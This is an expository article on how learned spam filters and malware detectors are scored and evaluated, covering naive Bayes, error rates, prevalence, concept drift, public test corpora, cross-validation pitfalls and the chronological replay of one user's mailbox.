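# What spam filtering taught about testing learned security classifiers against changing attacks

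## How learned spam filters work and why their errors are hard to measure

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam, which is unwanted bulk mail, and ham, which is legitimate mail. Ham goes to the inbox, and spam goes to a quarantine folder that the user rarely or never opens. The first filters followed rules that people wrote by hand. From the late 1990s, developers turned to learned classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to tell classes of items apart. Email became one of the first places where such programs ran at scale against people with a reason to defeat them. Spammers earn money when their messages arrive, and they rewrite the messages when a filter stops them, so a filter's score on last year's mail may not predict its score on next year's. Developers of malware detectors, which sort programs into malicious and benign, faced the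 same problem some years later.

### From words to a score

Hand-written rules do well at first. In the essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham describes spending about six months writing them. A check for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent of the spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules misclassified more legitimate mail. He then stopped looking for signs of spam himself and had a program count words.

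*Email Spam Filtering*, a survey by Cormack (2008), gives the example of a training set with 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages in which the word "money" occurs in 100 of the spam and 5 of the ham. The odds that a message containing "money" is spam are 100 to 5, or 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95. The word's absence is much weaker evidence, because 900 spam and 995 ham messages lack it, which is close to even odds. For this reason, many filters ignore missing words. A word that has appeared in one spam message and no ham would give infinite odds, so developers usually add a small constant to both counts.

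Each such word is a feature, a property of the message that the classifier can use as evidence. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) represents a message as a list of ones and zeros that records which words of the vocabulary it contains. Sahami and colleagues added to this list some 35 phrases, such as "only $", and about 20 non-textual features, including the sender's type of domain and the hour of arrival (most junk came at night).

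To combine the evidence, the early learned filters used naive Bayes, a method that adds up the logarithms of odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{ham}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{ham})}$$

The first term on the right is the odds that a message is spam before its words are considered, which depend only on how much of the mail is spam. Each feature $x_i$ then raises or lowers the total. The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent within each class. In Graham's mail, "sex" on its own indicated spam with probability 0.97 and "sexy" with 0.99. Those are odds of about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1, which multiply to roughly 3,200 to 1, or 99.97%. But two such words are hardly independent, so the formula overstates the evidence the second one adds. Cormack makes the same point about "sildenafil" and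 "Viagra", and notes that naive Bayes filters sort mail adequately even when their probabilities are far from accurate. The result is safer to read as a score for ranking messages than as a literal probability.

Filters also treat some words as evidence that a message is legitimate. In Graham's collection, "though" and "tonight" lowered the spam score about as much as "unsubscribe" raised it. This protects an ordinary message that happens to mention sex, but spammers later exploited it by padding their mail with harmless words.

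The filter flags every message that scores above a threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If losing a ham message is $\lambda$ times as bad as letting a spam message in, and if the score were the true probability $p$ that a message is spam, flagging would do less harm on average than delivering whenever $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Graham's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 9, and the 0.999 used by Sahami and colleagues corresponds to 999. Neither threshold was based on measurements of harm. Graham remarked that the exact position hardly mattered because few messages scored in the middle of the range. Sahami and colleagues doubted that the probabilities were accurate, but kept 0.999 because it looked reasonable when they inspected the scores.

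A learned malware detector works the same way on programs. Its features can be short sequences of bytes or machine instructions, for example, and its training examples are programs known to be malicious or benign. According to *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012), this approach is attractive because it saves analysts from having to study each new specimen and write a detection method for it by hand.

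### Two error rates, and what they leave out

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items, such as ham or benign programs, that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so a single pair of rates describes a filter at only one threshold.

To compare filters across all thresholds, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Cormack reports that spam filters typically reach 0.999 or more, but a filter with a high AUC can still miss a lot of spam. By assuming a shape for the curve, Cormack estimates that a filter with an AUC of 0.98 would miss about 80% of the spam if its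 threshold allowed only one false positive per thousand ham messages. At an AUC of 0.9992, it would still miss about 10%.

Both error rates also leave out how common harmful items are. That share of all incoming items is the prevalence, and it governs precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The relation is easiest to write in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}}\times\frac{1-\text{false negative rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

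If a classifier has a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the last factor is 0.98/0.001, or 980, wherever the classifier runs. The results per 100,000 incoming items are as follows.

| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 78,400 of 80,000 | 20 of 20,000 | 99.97% |
| 1% | 980 of 1,000 | 99 of 99,000 | 91% |
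| 0.1% | 98 of 100 | about 100 of 99,900 | 50% |

The classifier is the same in every row. On a mailbox full of spam, its alarms are almost always right, but for an analyst checking programs of which one in a thousand is malicious, half the alarms would be false. A precision figure from a test set therefore applies only where the ratio of malicious to benign items is similar. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term "spatial bias" for test sets whose ratio matches no realistic deployment, and lists it as one of two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. Plain accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, has the same weakness. Where 95% of the mail is spam, a filter that flags everything is 95% accurate.

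### Why a low error rate is hard to confirm

False positives, legitimate messages that a filter mistakes for spam, matter most to users but are the errors testers see least. Users can see the spam that reaches their inbox, but a misfiled legitimate message sits in a folder that nobody reads. Graham noticed that the better a filter gets, the more readily its users ignore everything it catches. Some anti-spam systems refuse a message before receiving its text, so nobody can check afterwards whether it was legitimate.

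Measuring rare errors also takes a lot of mail. If a filter makes no mistake on $n$ ham messages, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1% at that confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 ham messages in a row without an error.

Lost messages also differ in how much harm they cause. Cormack once blocked a flood of bounced mail with a rule he wrote himself against messages that quoted his address without his name, and the rule also caught a foreign embassy's answer about his visa application. Losing an airline's advertising matters less than losing its electronic ticket, but the traveller will notice that the ticket is missing and look for it. Losing a spouse's note to come home right away may cause harm without the recipient noticing that the note is missing. The false positive rate counts each of these losses as one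 error. Cormack accepts it as a reasonable first measure, but warns that such failures are rare and their causes and consequences too varied for ordinary statistical inference.

Filter errors are also hard to measure because people supply the ground truth, the labels that testers treat as correct, and people disagree. Cormack's survey reports that one researcher, Yerazunis, carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and contradicted himself on 3 of them, or 0.16%. Hotmail users who classified a random selection of their own mail erred on about 3%. In a web experiment with 357,380 judgments on 92,186 messages, volunteers disagreed with each other about 10% of the time and with the official label about 7% of the time. Even Yerazunis's rate is higher than the 0.1% in the example above. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect filter would appear to misclassify 3% of the messages, and a tester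 could not tell it from a mediocre one without rechecking the messages on which the filter and the labels disagree.

### What changes, and who causes it

All of this would be true even if mail stayed the same, but mail changes over time, which researchers call drift. The term covers different kinds of change, which affect a classifier differently.

The prevalence of spam can change while spam and ham each look the same as before. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues call this prior probability shift in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). At a fixed threshold, the two error rates stay the same but precision changes, as in the table. Only the first term of the naive Bayes sum becomes outdated, and adding a constant to every score corrects it. For example, if a filter was trained on half spam and half ham and 80% of its mail is now spam, the constant is $\log 4$.

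A change in what a class looks like does more harm, since it alters the error rates. New products, phrases and disguises shift the word frequencies the filter learned from, and adjusting a single constant cannot correct for this. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) measures the effect for web addresses in phishing attacks (fraudulent messages that try to steal personal information). A classifier trained and tested on 2016 data detected 86.3% of the phishing addresses and wrongly flagged 10.8% of the harmless ones. The same method, trained on 2016 data and tested on 2019 data, detected 56.2% and wrongly flagged 21.4%. A classifier trained and tested on 2019 data detected 83.1%, so the drop was not simply due to 2019 being a harder year. Some of the drop may still come from differences between the repositories that supplied the data, and it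 did not grow steadily with time, since the 2016 classifier detected 65.9% on 2021 data.

What counts as spam can also change. A reader may tire of a shop's newsletter and start reporting it as spam, even though the newsletter hasn't changed. The old labels no longer match what the reader wants filtered, so training the filter further on them doesn't help. Graham wanted each user to have a separately trained filter partly so that they could define spam for themselves.

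The literature has no agreed names for these changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses "concept shift" for changes in what the labels mean. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the same term for a change in how the classes look, at least in problems where the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Singh and colleagues call that change "virtual" drift. In spam filtering, prevalence and how the classes look routinely change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this case aside because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve.

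These names describe kinds of change, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues insist on keeping separate from causes. For security, the important distinction is between ordinary causes and opponents, and Singh and colleagues draw it for malware. Malware writers fix bugs, add functions and switch compilers, as any programmer does, and this changes how their programs look without any intent to deceive. Many also run their programs through packers, tools that encrypt or compress the code differently for each copy so that scanners will not recognise it. The resulting change is adversarial drift, which opponents cause in order to defeat the classifier. When Singh and colleagues removed the packing from more than 3,500 samples of three malware families, collected over five years, they found hardly any drift in the pairs of consecutive instructions underneath, and retraining a classifier barely changed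 its accuracy. They warn against extending this result to malware in general, but it does suggest that the amount of drift depends a good deal on which features one measures.

The harmless class changes too. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which studies attacks in network traffic, describes drift in that traffic as permanent and only partly adversarial, and says it affects the background as well as the attacks.

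Ordinary drift happens regardless of the filter. Christmas advertising, for example, arrives in December whatever software the recipient runs. Spammers, however, choose their next disguise based on which filters stopped the last one. Recorded mail therefore shows how spammers responded to the filters in use at the time, but not how they would respond to the filter being tested. Work on one problem also does not necessarily address the other. For malware detectors, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that adapting to drift and resisting deliberate evasion were largely separate.

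### Fawcett's case for testing filters "in vivo"

Most of these difficulties had been described in print by 2003. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Tom Fawcett (2003) of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories complained that researchers treated spam as a static text classification problem. He asked them to study filtering under working conditions, on a live account that receives mail over time and serves a person.

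Fawcett first examined prevalence, the share of mail that is spam. It ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% in the research collections of the time, but this might only reflect differences between people. To show change over time, he combined a 2002 archive of spam, with about 146 messages a week, with ham he had saved himself, about 12 messages a week. The weekly share of spam ranged from 67% to 99%. At 12 messages a week, collecting the 3,000 ham messages needed to confirm a false positive rate below 0.1% would take nearly five years. Better evidence came from a single real user, Kristian Eide, who had counted his own spam and ham for a month. His daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Fawcett argued that the volumes of spam and ham vary independently because spammers and legitimate correspondents have little to do with each other, so no fixed prevalence will be right.

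Researchers also had no firm basis for weighing one kind of error against the other. One data-mining contest required a false positive rate of at most 1%, with no stated reason. Graham counted every word in his legitimate mail twice, which Fawcett interpreted as treating a false positive as twice as bad as a missed spam. Other researchers tried ratios of 1, 10 and 100. Only the user knows how much harm a lost message does, and the harm varies from user to user.

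Fawcett then asked how much the swings in Eide's mailbox could matter for a comparison of filters. He used a scale from Chris Drummond and Robert Holte that folds prevalence and costs into one number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PCF}=\frac{p(\text{spam})\cdot \text{cost(FN)}}{p(\text{spam})\cdot \text{cost(FN)}+p(\text{ham})\cdot \text{cost(FP)}}$$

FN and FP stand for false negative and false positive. Near 0 on the scale, only false positives matter, and near 1, only false negatives (missed spam) do. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, a day with 32% spam sits at $0.32/(0.32+6.8)$, about 0.04, and a day with 90% spam sits at $0.9/(0.9+1)$, about 0.47. One month of one person's mail therefore covered more than two fifths of the scale.

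Within that range, the better filter for a single user can change from one day of the month to another. In an invented example, filter A flags 0.1% of ham and misses 20% of spam, while filter B flags 2% of ham and misses 5% of spam. Each missed spam message adds one point to a filter's score and each flagged ham message adds ten, so a lower score is better. On a day with 320 spam and 680 ham messages, A scores about 71 and B about 152. On a day with 900 spam and 100 ham, A scores 181 and B 65. B becomes the better filter when spam exceeds about 56% of messages.

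The argument doesn't apply when one filter is better on both error rates, because that filter is better at every prevalence and cost ratio. Fawcett compared no actual filters, so he showed how much room there was for rankings to flip, but not that any did. The width of the range also depends on the assumed cost ratio of ten. With the ratio of 999 implied by Sahami and colleagues' threshold, Eide's month would shrink to less than a hundredth of the scale, at the end where false positives are nearly all that counts. The relative weight of the two errors would still shift about nineteenfold between his lightest and heaviest days, because that factor depends only on the mail. A test that reports one ranking at one prevalence and one cost ratio doesn't show whether the ranking holds at others, which is why Fawcett wanted results over a range of both.

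He also tracked the topics of spam by testing, for each week of the 2002 archive, whether a word appeared significantly more often than its yearly average. Words such as "free" and "click" came and went all year. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" rose together in week 18, when many messages asked for help in moving money out of a Nigerian bank. "Christmas" rose late in the year and would presumably do so again. A flood of advertisements for playing cards with pictures of wanted Iraqi officials arrived in April 2003, and within months few of the terms peculiar to them had much predictive value left. Constant, seasonal and one-off topics therefore overlap, and a filter that forgets old mail too quickly will have to relearn the seasonal ones every year.

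Spammers had also begun to disguise words, writing "v.ia.g.ra" or putting invisible formatting codes in the middle of words. People could still read the message, but a program that counted words would split the disguised ones into fragments. Some filters removed the codes and treated their presence as further evidence of spam. Fawcett expected the disguises to keep changing, and thought that more of the work would shift from improving learning methods to finding features that could keep up with new distortions. He pointed out that data miners were not used to data that react to being mined, and suggested that they might have to conceal their methods or update them more often.

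In 2003, Fawcett could not measure any of this properly. The public collections that held both spam and legitimate mail lacked reliable dates, and the dated archives held only spam, often gathered from several mailboxes or from addresses set up to attract it. He wrote that collecting more spam was easy but that few people would hand over their private correspondence.

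## The first Bayesian filters and their small test collections

In a 1998 paper, Sahami and colleagues came close to the test Fawcett asked for five years later. They tested one filter design on mail that people had saved and on all the mail one user received in a week, and the results differed greatly. Most later studies used only saved mail, because that was the data researchers could share.

### Saved mail and an ordinary week

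For the first test, Sahami and colleagues took 1,789 messages from existing mail folders, 1,578 spam and 211 ham. They trained a naive Bayes filter on the earliest 1,538 and tested it on the 251 that arrived later. With words as its only features, the filter missed 5.7% of the spam and flagged 6.6% of the ham. Adding hand-picked phrases hardly helped. After they added the non-textual features, the filter missed 1.7% of the spam and flagged no ham.

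How much that zero is worth depends on the number of ham messages in the test, which Sahami and colleagues did not give. The $3/n$ limit on the true false positive rate approximates the rate $p$ at which a clean run over $n$ ham messages, which has probability $(1-p)^n$, still happens 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, put this limit at 9.5%. That corresponds to about 30 ham messages, as expected if ham made up 11.8% of the test messages, its share of the whole collection. But the published percentages suggest a larger number. They fit 76 ham and 175 spam messages, with 5 ham messages flagged in the words-only run and 4 in the run with phrases. For 76 ham messages, the limit is 3.9%. So a filter that loses one legitimate message in 26 could have achieved the perfect score, or one that loses one in ten or eleven if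 Cormack and Lynam's figure is right.

In another experiment in the same paper, Sahami and colleagues tested whether a filter would do better if it learned pornographic spam and other spam as separate classes. It did much worse. For comparison, they retrained the ordinary two-class filter on a collection with 972 spam messages instead of 1,578, and again 211 ham. This time it flagged 2 of the 76 test ham messages (2.6%). If these were the same 76 messages as before, as the counts suggest, then the earlier result of no flagged ham depended on which spam the filter had learned from.

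Sahami and colleagues saw a different weakness in their data. The owners of the folders had already read and deleted many legitimate messages, so the saved ham was mostly mail worth keeping. A news bulletin that someone reads once and deletes is also ham, but it looks more like spam than a colleague's letter does. They therefore trained the filter on 2,593 messages from one user's previous year and tested it on all 222 messages of the following week. It missed 9 of 45 spam messages (20%) and flagged 3 of 177 ham messages as spam (1.7%). Cormack and Lynam calculate 95% confidence intervals of 9.6% to 34.6% for the rate of missed spam and 0.3% to 4.9% for the rate of flagged ham.

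The rise in false positives from zero to 1.7% could easily be chance. The rise in missed spam from 1.7% to 20% is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear because the users, the spam and the training mail all changed between the two tests. The training mail probably mattered. Spam made up 88% of the saved collection but only a fifth of the user's mail that week, and the higher proportion raised every message's score regardless of its words. A full year of mail would also contain legitimate newsletters and advertisements, which make commercial words weaker evidence of spam.

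Sahami and colleagues examined the three legitimate messages their filter had flagged as spam. One was spam that someone had forwarded to the user with a comment, and the other two were news stories about hype in the search engine business, which the user did not much care about. The researchers concluded that the filter was ready for commercial use. Cormack later reviewed the same results and took them as a sign that the error rate was too high for the filter to be useful. Three messages are weak evidence for either conclusion. At three a week, such a filter would flag about 150 legitimate messages a year, and the first three do not show how important the rest would be.

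The method reached ordinary users a few years later through Graham's essay "A Plan for Spam". According to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), the essay dramatically changed the fight against spam when it appeared in August 2002. When Cormack and Lynam looked for working filters to test in early 2004, all the statistical ones they found had been influenced by it. Support vector machines, which were more sophisticated classifiers, did very well in research papers, but Cormack and Lynam could not find an installable filter that used them. Researchers were mostly testing classifiers and mail prepared for experiments, while users ran programs derived from Graham's on raw mail.

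### Public corpora and the missing ham

The mail that Sahami and colleagues used never became public, so nobody else could run a filter on it. Researchers in other areas of text classification compared their methods on shared corpora, such as a large set of labelled Reuters news stories. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues wanted a shared corpus for spam, but ran into the privacy problem that Fawcett later described. The public corpora of the period got around the lack of publishable ham in different ways, and each left out something that a filter in use would have had.

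| Corpus | Ham | Spam | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spambase | 2,788 filed work and personal messages | 1,813, from a postmaster and from people who had filed spam | The messages; only 57 numbers describe each |
| Ling-Spam | 2,412 from a linguistics mailing list | 481 from one researcher's mail | Headers, dates, formatting, same-day duplicates, a common source |
| PU1, PU2, PU3, PUA | 3,508 from individual recipients | 2,449 from the same recipients | Readable words, headers, dates, repeated spam, most mail from regular correspondents |
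| SpamAssassin | 4,149 from various sources | 1,885 from various sources | A single mailbox in order of arrival |
| Enron-Spam | Mail of six Enron employees | Spam from other sources | A common source |

The oldest is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase*, which George Forman and three others at Hewlett-Packard Labs compiled in 1999. Instead of the messages, they published measurements of how often each of 48 words and 6 punctuation marks or symbols occurs and how long the runs of capital letters are. A classifier trained on these data cannot use any other words, so Spambase is no use for studying new topics or new disguises. Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999) warned in *SPAM E-mail Database* that the name "george" and the telephone area code 650 are signs of ham in Spambase, because the ham came from people in and around one laboratory. They advised anyone building a filter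 for general use to hide such clues or collect ham much more widely.

For Ling-Spam, Androutsopoulos and colleagues took their ham from the archives of the Linguist list, whose moderators kept spam out, and added 481 spam messages that one of them had received. (Cormack's review gives the number as 841, but its chart of the results shows 481.) A classifier could do well on this mixture by learning to tell linguistics from everything else. Androutsopoulos and colleagues admitted that the list was narrower in topic than most people's mail, but noted that it also carried job postings, software announcements and even angry exchanges. They claimed only "useful preliminary conclusions" until better public corpora became available. They also suggested that the mixture was fairly realistic for the more modest task of protecting an open mailing list from spam.

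PU1, the first of the PU corpora, drew its ham and spam from the same person's mail. To protect the correspondence, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, replaced every distinct word and punctuation mark with a number, so that the subject line "Get rich now!" became "1 2 3 4". A filter that only counts words works as well on these numbers, but they don't preserve spelling, so no filter can use the resemblance between "V1agra" and "Viagra".

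They also kept only the first five messages from each sender, which cut the ham from 1,182 messages to 618. They reasoned that by the sixth message the user would have added the sender to an address book, so the filter would no longer need to examine that sender's mail. This made the corpus harder than a real mailbox in one respect, because mail from regular correspondents is easy to recognise. According to Cormack and Lynam, such rules removed about half of the spam and 80% of the ham across the four PU corpora.

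The disguise also limited what others could do with PU1. Androutsopoulos and colleagues compared their filter with the 58 keyword patterns built into Microsoft Outlook 2000. They had to run the patterns on the undisguised mail, which only they had. The patterns caught 53% of the spam and, judging from the published precision, flagged 13 of the 618 ham messages.

The SpamAssassin corpus, named after a widely used free filter, has real messages with nearly complete headers. They come from mailing lists, the filter's developers and other sources at various times, so they do not show what any one person received, or in what order. Cormack notes that developers used the corpus mainly to build SpamAssassin and other practical filters, so one of those filters may score well on it partly because it was developed using the same messages.

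Enron-Spam, which used mail from employees of the collapsed energy company Enron, put messages in chronological order again. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* describes six datasets, each combining one employee's ham with fresh spam, with each class in chronological order and the proportion of spam varied. But the spam had not been sent to the mailboxes that supplied the ham, and a classifier could still detect that difference.

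Cormack and Lynam ran four working filters on Ling-Spam and showed that this kind of preparation could make a corpus very different from ordinary mail. SpamAssassin missed 95.4% of the spam, Bogofilter 59.5% and SpamProbe 31.3%, and none of the three flagged any ham. CRM114 missed only 11.2% of the spam but flagged 54.9% of the ham. On one person's complete mail, none of the four missed more than 7% of the spam.

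SpamAssassin adds up points from hand-written rules and a learned component, but Ling-Spam has no headers, line breaks or capital letters for those rules to match. Cormack and Lynam did not know how to alter either the corpus or the filters to make the test valid. Cormack later reported that Bogofilter became competitive with the specially written classifiers once the messages were suitably reformatted. Since the wording was the same, Bogofilter's first result must have been mostly due to the format. The specially written classifiers may likewise owe some of their good results on Ling-Spam to its format, since they never had to read a raw message.

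Even so, the builders of these corpora got much of what they wanted. Because so many groups had used the same 2,893 Ling-Spam messages, Cormack could plot the errors of thirteen methods in a single chart. No one could do that with the mail Sahami and colleagues used in 1998, or check whether the three lost messages were as unimportant as they thought.

### Why cross-validation flatters a filter

Sahami and colleagues had split their mail by date, but Androutsopoulos and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to reduce random variation. They divided the corpus at random into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. This does reduce random variation. Because every message is tested once, Ling-Spam supplies 2,412 tests on ham, compared with 76 from the 1998 collection. If a filter misclassifies none of them, the upper limit on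 its false positive rate falls to 0.12%. But a random split doesn't resemble a spam filter's real task, so this added precision isn't useful.

Cormack and Lynam ask what happens to a burst of five nearly identical spam messages. In a real inbox, the first arrives when the filter has never seen anything like it. The filter may well let it through, the user reports the mistake, and the filter then catches the other four. In cross-validation, the five messages scatter over the ten parts. When the filter is tested on one of them, it has seen no sibling in training only if all four siblings landed in the same part as the tested message. Each does so with probability 1/10, so the chance is

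$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^4=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Suppose a filter always misses the first message of a new campaign and always catches the rest. It misses 20% of messages when tested in order of arrival, but only about 0.01% under cross-validation. Real filters do better on first messages because new campaigns share some vocabulary with old ones, but cross-validation hardly tests whether they catch these messages.

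Ling-Spam and PU1 reduce this problem by leaving out duplicates that arrived on the same day, but they still contain copies from different days and copies with altered wording. Those remaining copies make the measured error rate too low. Deleting duplicates makes it too high, because it removes messages that a filter in use would catch easily. The published results are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

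A random split also lets the filter train on messages that arrived after the ones it is tested on. The spam in PU1 covers 22 months, and on average about half of the training spam arrived after the message being tested. The filter may therefore have already learned the vocabulary of a topic when it is tested on the first spam about it. Each test also uses nine tenths of the corpus for training, about 2,600 labelled messages for Ling-Spam, while someone who has just installed a filter rarely has even several hundred.

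To see how much the test method matters, Cormack and his colleague Andrej Bratko tested the same filters on the same large corpus by cross-validation, by training on the first 90% of the mail and testing on the last 10%, and by chronological replay, in which a filter receives messages one at a time in order of arrival. The results differed substantially. Under cross-validation, Bogofilter did about as well as a support vector machine and logistic regression, two standard learning methods. In the replay it did better than both, although those two had to be adapted to learn message by message, which may have hurt their results. Filters based on data compression did best in all three tests, so cross-validation did identify the best group. Cormack advises measuring how much a test's assumptions matter, since he thinks it would be as wrong to reject every cross-validation result as to assume that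 such results hold for real mail.

### Single scores that hide the errors

The early studies also tended to combine a filter's two error rates into one number. The simplest is accuracy, but Cormack and Lynam show that tuning a filter to maximise it can cause the filter to flag far more legitimate mail. On a mailbox that was 82% spam, SpamAssassin at its normal threshold had an accuracy of 98.8%, flagging 6 of 9,038 legitimate messages and missing 1.5% of the spam. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, 99.3%, it missed only 0.5% of the spam but flagged about 146 legitimate messages.

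Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, so Androutsopoulos and colleagues proposed weighted accuracy, which counts every ham message as $\lambda$ messages. They set $\lambda$ according to what happens to a blocked message. If the filter deletes it, $\lambda$ is 999. If the filter returns it with a request to resend it to a private address and a riddle to stop automatic replies, $\lambda$ is 9, or 1 if the recipient doesn't mind giving the sender extra work. These scenarios make the choice of $\lambda$ less arbitrary, but the values are still guesses.

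With a large $\lambda$, weighted accuracy is close to 100% for almost any cautious filter. On Ling-Spam with $\lambda=999$, one version of the filter scored 99.912%. Using no filter at all scores 99.980%, because every ham message then arrives and the 481 missed spam messages hardly count. To make such cases visible, Androutsopoulos and colleagues introduced the total cost ratio, which divides the cost of having no filter by the cost of the filter's errors:

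$$\text{TCR}=\frac{\text{number of spam messages}}{\lambda\times\text{ham flagged}+\text{spam missed}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the user is better off without the filter. The version that scored 99.912% had a ratio of 0.23, while another version, which reduced words to their base forms, had a ratio of 2.86. Judging by the published precision, the first version flagged two of the 2,412 ham messages as spam and the second flagged none, although the first caught more of the spam.

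Ling-Spam has only 481 spam messages, so a single flagged ham message at $\lambda=999$ limits the ratio to at most 481/999, or about 0.48. A filter with a true false positive rate of 1 in 3,000 has about a 45% chance of classifying all of Ling-Spam's ham correctly, so whether it looks clearly useful or worse than no filter depends largely on chance. Androutsopoulos and colleagues noticed this sensitivity. Their filter beat having no filter only when it used exactly 300 words as features and all the available training mail, and they concluded that it was not safe enough for a system that deletes the mail it blocks.

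The ratio also changes with the prevalence of spam, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. With $\lambda=999$ again, a filter that flags 0.1% of ham and misses 20% of spam has a total cost ratio of 0.19 in a mailbox with Ling-Spam's 16.6% spam, so the user would be better off without it. In a mailbox with 80% spam, the ratio is 2.2. Two studies that report different ratios on different corpora may therefore have tested equally good filters.

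A reader who disagrees with the chosen $\lambda$ usually cannot calculate the errors from the ratio. For example, Zhang and colleagues published only total cost ratios in a comparison of classifiers. For $\lambda=999$, Cormack and Lynam could deduce that the best classifiers had flagged no ham in the SpamAssassin corpus, because the reported ratio was about 12 and a single flagged ham message would have kept it below 2. For $\lambda=9$, they could recover neither error rate. Even the finding of no flagged ham is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues had adjusted the threshold to get the best ratio on that same corpus.

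## The Mr X mailbox and the TREC Spam Track

Cormack and Lynam avoided most of these problems by recording all the mail received by one person, whom they call X, and replaying it to filters in order. X had used the same email address for 20 years, and variants of it appeared on web pages and in newsgroups. He started filtering in 2002, when spam passed 20% of his mail and he overlooked two important messages that arrived among bursts of spam. From August 2003 to March 2004 he received 49,086 messages, 9,038 of them ham and 40,048 spam. The collection has more than twice as much ham as the SpamAssassin corpus, and nobody had removed headers, duplicates or messages from regular correspondents.

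### How the replay worked

The replay software gives a filter one raw message at a time, and the filter returns a verdict and a score. The software records both and then gives the filter the message's true label, so the filter can learn from it before the next message arrives. Each filter starts with an empty memory, as it would for a new user.

Cormack and Lynam tested eleven variants of six free filters. Seven received the true labels. Three configurations of SpamAssassin did not. One of these used only the hand-written rules, and the other two trained on SpamAssassin's own judgments. The eleventh variant was the record of how X and his copy of SpamAssassin had classified the mail at the time, with X correcting the errors he noticed.

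That record also supplied the first version of the labels, which was not accurate enough. To correct it, Cormack and Lynam ran filters on the mail and had X rejudge every message on which a filter and the label disagreed. They fixed the wrong labels and repeated the process until a round changed nothing. The first round moved 278 messages from ham to spam. By the end, according to their *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, 421 messages labelled ham had turned out to be spam, and 8 labelled spam had turned out to be ham.

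If those 421 errors had stayed in the labels, a filter that correctly flagged all of them would have appeared to have a false positive rate of at least 4.5% (421 of 9,451 ham messages), when the best filters' real rate was less than 0.1%. About three fifths of the errors were backscatter, the undeliverable messages that other people's mail servers returned to X after spammers forged his address as the sender. A burst of backscatter overwhelmed him, and he skipped many of the messages without judging them. In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2006) concludes that a lack of complaints from the user is not sufficient evidence that a filter classified a message correctly.

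Re-judging only the disagreements between X and the filters takes much less work than judging all 49,086 messages twice, but it misses any error that X and every filter share. Cormack and Lynam later looked for such errors in the results of dozens of other filters on the same mail and found none.

### What the filters lost and missed

The table gives the results for all eleven variants. The last column shows how the share of missed spam changed over the eight months, estimated from a fitted curve.

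| Variant | Ham flagged, of 9,038 | Spam missed | Spam missed, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpamAssassin, rules and learning | 6 | 1.51% | 1.68% to 1.36% |
| SpamAssassin, learning only | 15 | 2.10% | 2.51% to 1.74% |
| SpamAssassin, rules only | 17 | 9.49% | 7.73% to 11.37% |
| SpamAssassin, trained by its own rules | 6 | 7.49% | 16.07% to 2.67% |
| SpamAssassin, trained by its own verdicts | 10 | 8.11% | 18.03% to 2.67% |
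| SpamAssassin with X, as it happened | 8 | 1.06% | 1.67% to 0.64% |
| Bogofilter | 7 | 6.63% | 7.95% to 5.50% |
| SpamBayes | 15 | 5.86% | 5.91% to 5.82% |
| SpamProbe | 31 | 1.03% | 1.29% to 0.81% |
| DSPAM | 116 | 1.98% | 7.02% to 0.23% |
| CRM114 | 295 | 0.99% | 1.90% to 0.45% |

The best variant combined SpamAssassin's rules with its learning component. It flagged 6 ham messages as spam and missed 605 spam messages, fewer of each than either component alone. With the best filters, the spam reaching X fell from about 150 messages a day to about 2. The row for X is not directly comparable because it counts an error as corrected if he caught it.

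Even with 9,038 ham messages, the false positive rate remains uncertain. Six errors give a rate of 0.07%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 0.14%, so the test does not rule out a loss of one ham message in a thousand. The best filters made their few ham errors early and none in the second half of the mail. Cormack and Lynam say that a larger study would be needed to distinguish these filters' eventual error rate from zero.

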